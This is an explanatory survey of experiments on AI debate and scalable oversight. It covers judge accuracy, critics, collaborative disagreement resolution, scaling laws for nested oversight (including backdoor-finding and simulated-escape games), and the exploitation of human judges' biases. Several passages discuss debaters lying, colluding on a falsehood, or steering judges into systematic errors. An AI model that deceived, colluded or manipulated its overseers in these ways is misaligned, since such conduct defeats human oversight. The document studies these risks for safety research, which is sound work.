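When experiments train the debaters, it is hard to separate the debaters' failings from the judge's. To study the judge alone, researchers prompt existing models to debate, without training them on the protocol, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Prompted models don't play the optimal strategies assumed in the proofs, so these experiments can't show what training would produce. But they do test another assumption of the proofs, that the judge answers correctly when the debaters have argued well.

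A judge's accuracy also indicates how much a debater gains by defending the right answer. If the judge is right in 76% of debates, the debater with the right answer wins 76% of the time and the opponent wins 24%, an advantage of 52 percentage points. At 50% accuracy, the advantage disappears. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) bases a metric on a similar idea, scoring a protocol by how much it favours truth-telling over deception.

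### When only the debaters can read the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single adviser that argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half.

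| How the judge decides | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 48% | 60% |
| With a single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| After a debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one a judge seemed most likely to approve. This made the judge more accurate when models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised the judge. The result supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where a quotation can refute the lie.

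The main objection is that these judges lacked information, not ability. An AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. The experiment resembles Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, in which debaters reveal facts that the judge can check. It shows that opposing debaters bring out useful facts. In the proofs, debate does something harder by letting a judge settle a question that would be too difficult even with every fact available.

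In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat a single AI adviser on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see a text, and even then it did no better than letting the judge read the text. On the other tasks, it helped little or not at all.

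The single adviser is also a weak baseline. Because it defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 50%, however capable the adviser is. When the adviser chose its own answer in the 2024 study, the judge was equally likely to accept right and wrong choices. With an opponent present, the judge accepted far fewer wrong choices and slightly fewer right ones, so in the proofs' terms, soundness improved and completeness fell slightly.

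### When the judge can see everything

Recent experiments with newer models show more clearly when a critic helps. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles and hid nothing from the judge. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob said whether he agreed with it and why. They compared this with Alice defending her solution unopposed. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

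| Alice and Bob | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In all five pairings, the debating model was better than the judge at *solving* the problems, but Bob was clearly better at telling a right solution from a wrong one only in the three successful pairings. The judge in those three also tested Bob's objections, such as an input that would break the program, whereas the other two judges tended to summarise what he had said.

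Soundness proofs assume a competent opponent and a judge who recognises a real flaw. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

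These judges could work through Bob's counterexample themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a test on factual claims, which are harder to check. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which tested whether judges would follow the arguments or keep their existing views. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy was roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

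That is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above chance. A debater in training would win only about 15 percentage points more often by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. When the experimenters gave them no false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. One possible explanation is that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, and that Sonnet was too close to them in ability and Gemma too far below. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, since they were presumably furthest behind and still improved. The stronger AI judges had probably also seen the relevant facts in training, which left them less to learn from a debate.

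### Replacing the contest with cooperation

A debater must defend its answer even after the opponent has given it good reason to doubt that answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose removing this requirement. Two strong models look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the transcript and answers.

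Jiang and colleagues took questions from three hard tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 academic disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). They kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker. In the debate version, the same models defended their original answers for five turns.

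| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| (The better adviser's own answers) | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and pair of models. In debate, these judges did little or no better than the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two answers. They couldn't tell which side had the better case, so a debater would have no reason to prefer the truth. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 or 4 points better than disagreement resolution.

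The judge contributes little in the cooperative version. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. On roughly a third of the questions, the models agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. Trusting the better of the two models would have been slightly more accurate, although a judge may not know in advance which one that is.

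Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably accurate. Their proof assumes that a judge that cannot solve the original question can only guess which debater is right. Recursive protocols are designed on the opposite assumption, because they narrow the dispute to a small question that such a judge can answer. The theorem therefore fits the free-form debates in this experiment better than it fits prover-estimator debate or the protocol of Li and colleagues.

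The experiment also doesn't test deception. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" to a fundamentally dishonest model. But disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable. Two models that want the judge to accept the same falsehood could agree on it at once, and the judge would probably accept it. Zero-sum debate at least rewards one of them for objecting. The comparison measures how the two methods handle honest mistakes, but the proofs about debate are meant to hold even when a debater lies.

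#### The trouble with trusting the stronger model

Deferring to a capable model can make oversight look better than it is. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person alone scores 65% on average. If they answer what they know and copy the model on the rest, they score 82.5%, which is better than either alone. But they haven't caught any of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer, and if the model improves enough to get every question the person knows right, the combined score will be no higher than the model's own.

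Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that copying the model's answers explains part of an earlier experiment's success, in which people working with a chatbot beat both people and chatbots working alone. On the factual questions in that experiment, people who answered correctly had shorter conversations with the model. In a new experiment, GPT-3.5 alone got 75% right, people who talked to it got 69%, and people who also read a one-turn debate got 73%, so the short debates gave no advantage over copying the model.

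In one study's main experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. The models are old and the protocols simple, but the result bears on the assumption that a judge who has the means to check a claim will use them well. Better models won't make that assumption true.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

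The theorems let the debaters be far more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens as that gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

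With equal ratings this is 50%. An overseer 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance.

Each model had a general rating from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in a particular game. Engels and colleagues fitted a line relating general ability to skill in the game. The line is flat where a model is too weak to play or too strong to improve. A 400-point gap in general rating can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in the game.

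They estimated the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72% chance each would succeed together only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimates for a general gap of 400 points were:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
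| Mafia (finding a hidden traitor through discussion) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI | 9.4% |

Debate scores well above the other games because judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' success against them stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' success to stay flat, since both sides of an argument improve together. But the games have different baselines. The debate game follows the design of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Debate's 51.7% therefore isn't strong evidence of successful oversight.

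This game also differs from the debate in the theorems, where Alice plays against Bob and an honest debater's efforts to win help the judge. Engels and colleagues treat the judge as one player and the debaters as its opponents. The gap they study is therefore between the debaters and the judge, whereas the dangerous gap for most of the proofs is between Alice and Bob. The debaters in this game also argued freely, without splitting claims into smaller ones that the judge could check, and nobody trained them towards an equilibrium. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, so their analysis excludes collusion.

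The estimate therefore measures how well judges of different strengths cope with simple debates, mostly on questions about popular misconceptions. It doesn't give the failure rate of doubly-efficient debate or any other protocol with a proof.

### When most judges make the same mistake

A developer can deal with judges' random errors fairly easily by asking several judges and taking the majority verdict. A *systematic* error is one that most judges make on the same question, so adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely. AISI describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. That reduction fails if one of the questions looks easy but people reliably get it wrong.

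Skilled debaters make judges' mistakes a bigger problem because they can steer the debate toward questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a human judge answers 99% of a certain kind of question correctly. If the final question were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But if one debater can split a false claim so that the debate ends on a question from the other 1%, she can win every time. Her opponent may know the truth and say so, but the judge won't believe him. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-written research, where optimisation concentrates the mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

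#### Rhetoric as a source of error

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for errors of this kind in 369 people, each of whom judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches repeated an early framing, ran longer, used logical fallacies or added jargon. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

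The experiment tests whether verdicts depend only on the evidence, and evidently they also depend on how it is presented. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge and had pushed none the other way, so 8.6 points isn't the effect of average rhetoric. But training would also select for effective rhetoric.

A more important limit is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same. Bob couldn't point out a fallacy in Alice's new speech, although debate relies on such responses. The result shows that people can be manipulated while they read a debate, but it doesn't show how much of that effect would remain after a good reply. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the critic could respond, debate did delay the exploitation of an AI judge.

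#### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues suggest using diverse juries. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which summarises their argument about judge errors, found that this worked for people. When groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the case before the final answer did not improve accuracy further.

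AI juries did worse. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often gave up their answer during discussion, even when it was right. Discussion helped seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, the experimenters had also given those judges different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

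A jury can only correct errors that its members don't share. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, and formed every possible jury of three from five of them. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

#### Letting the critic overrule the judge

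Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes changing the protocol instead. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Before the debate, one debater, Bob, chooses a set of questions no larger than that share. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when her argument would survive any errors in a share ε of the answers.

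In the earlier example, a statistical assumption stands if most of 99 papers support it. If ε is 10% and the questions about those papers are the only ones that count, Bob can overrule the judge on nine of them. If 66 papers support the assumption, he can reduce Alice's count to 57, and she still wins with a majority. If 55 support it, he can reduce her count to 46, and she loses although she is right. The rule rejects some true claims in order to exclude false ones, as the earlier limits on fragility do.

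Bob can't write out a decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the judge. The developer can test the copy on random questions to see whether it overrules too often. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. He is also unsure what happens to the guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power.

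The share of questions that people judge wrongly also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates reach would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to show that people are reliable on those unusual questions.

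In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai raised the opposite problem. If the share is measured over all questions of some broad kind, the questions relevant to a given debate may be such a tiny part of the total that Bob could overrule the judge on every one. In the example, 99 papers are a negligible fraction of all the papers a person could be asked about, so Bob could reject all 99 and Alice would always lose.

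Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no true answers to compare with people's judgments. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, a developer could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The resulting ε would depend on how much usefulness the developer is willing to lose, and it could be well below the rate at which people are wrong.
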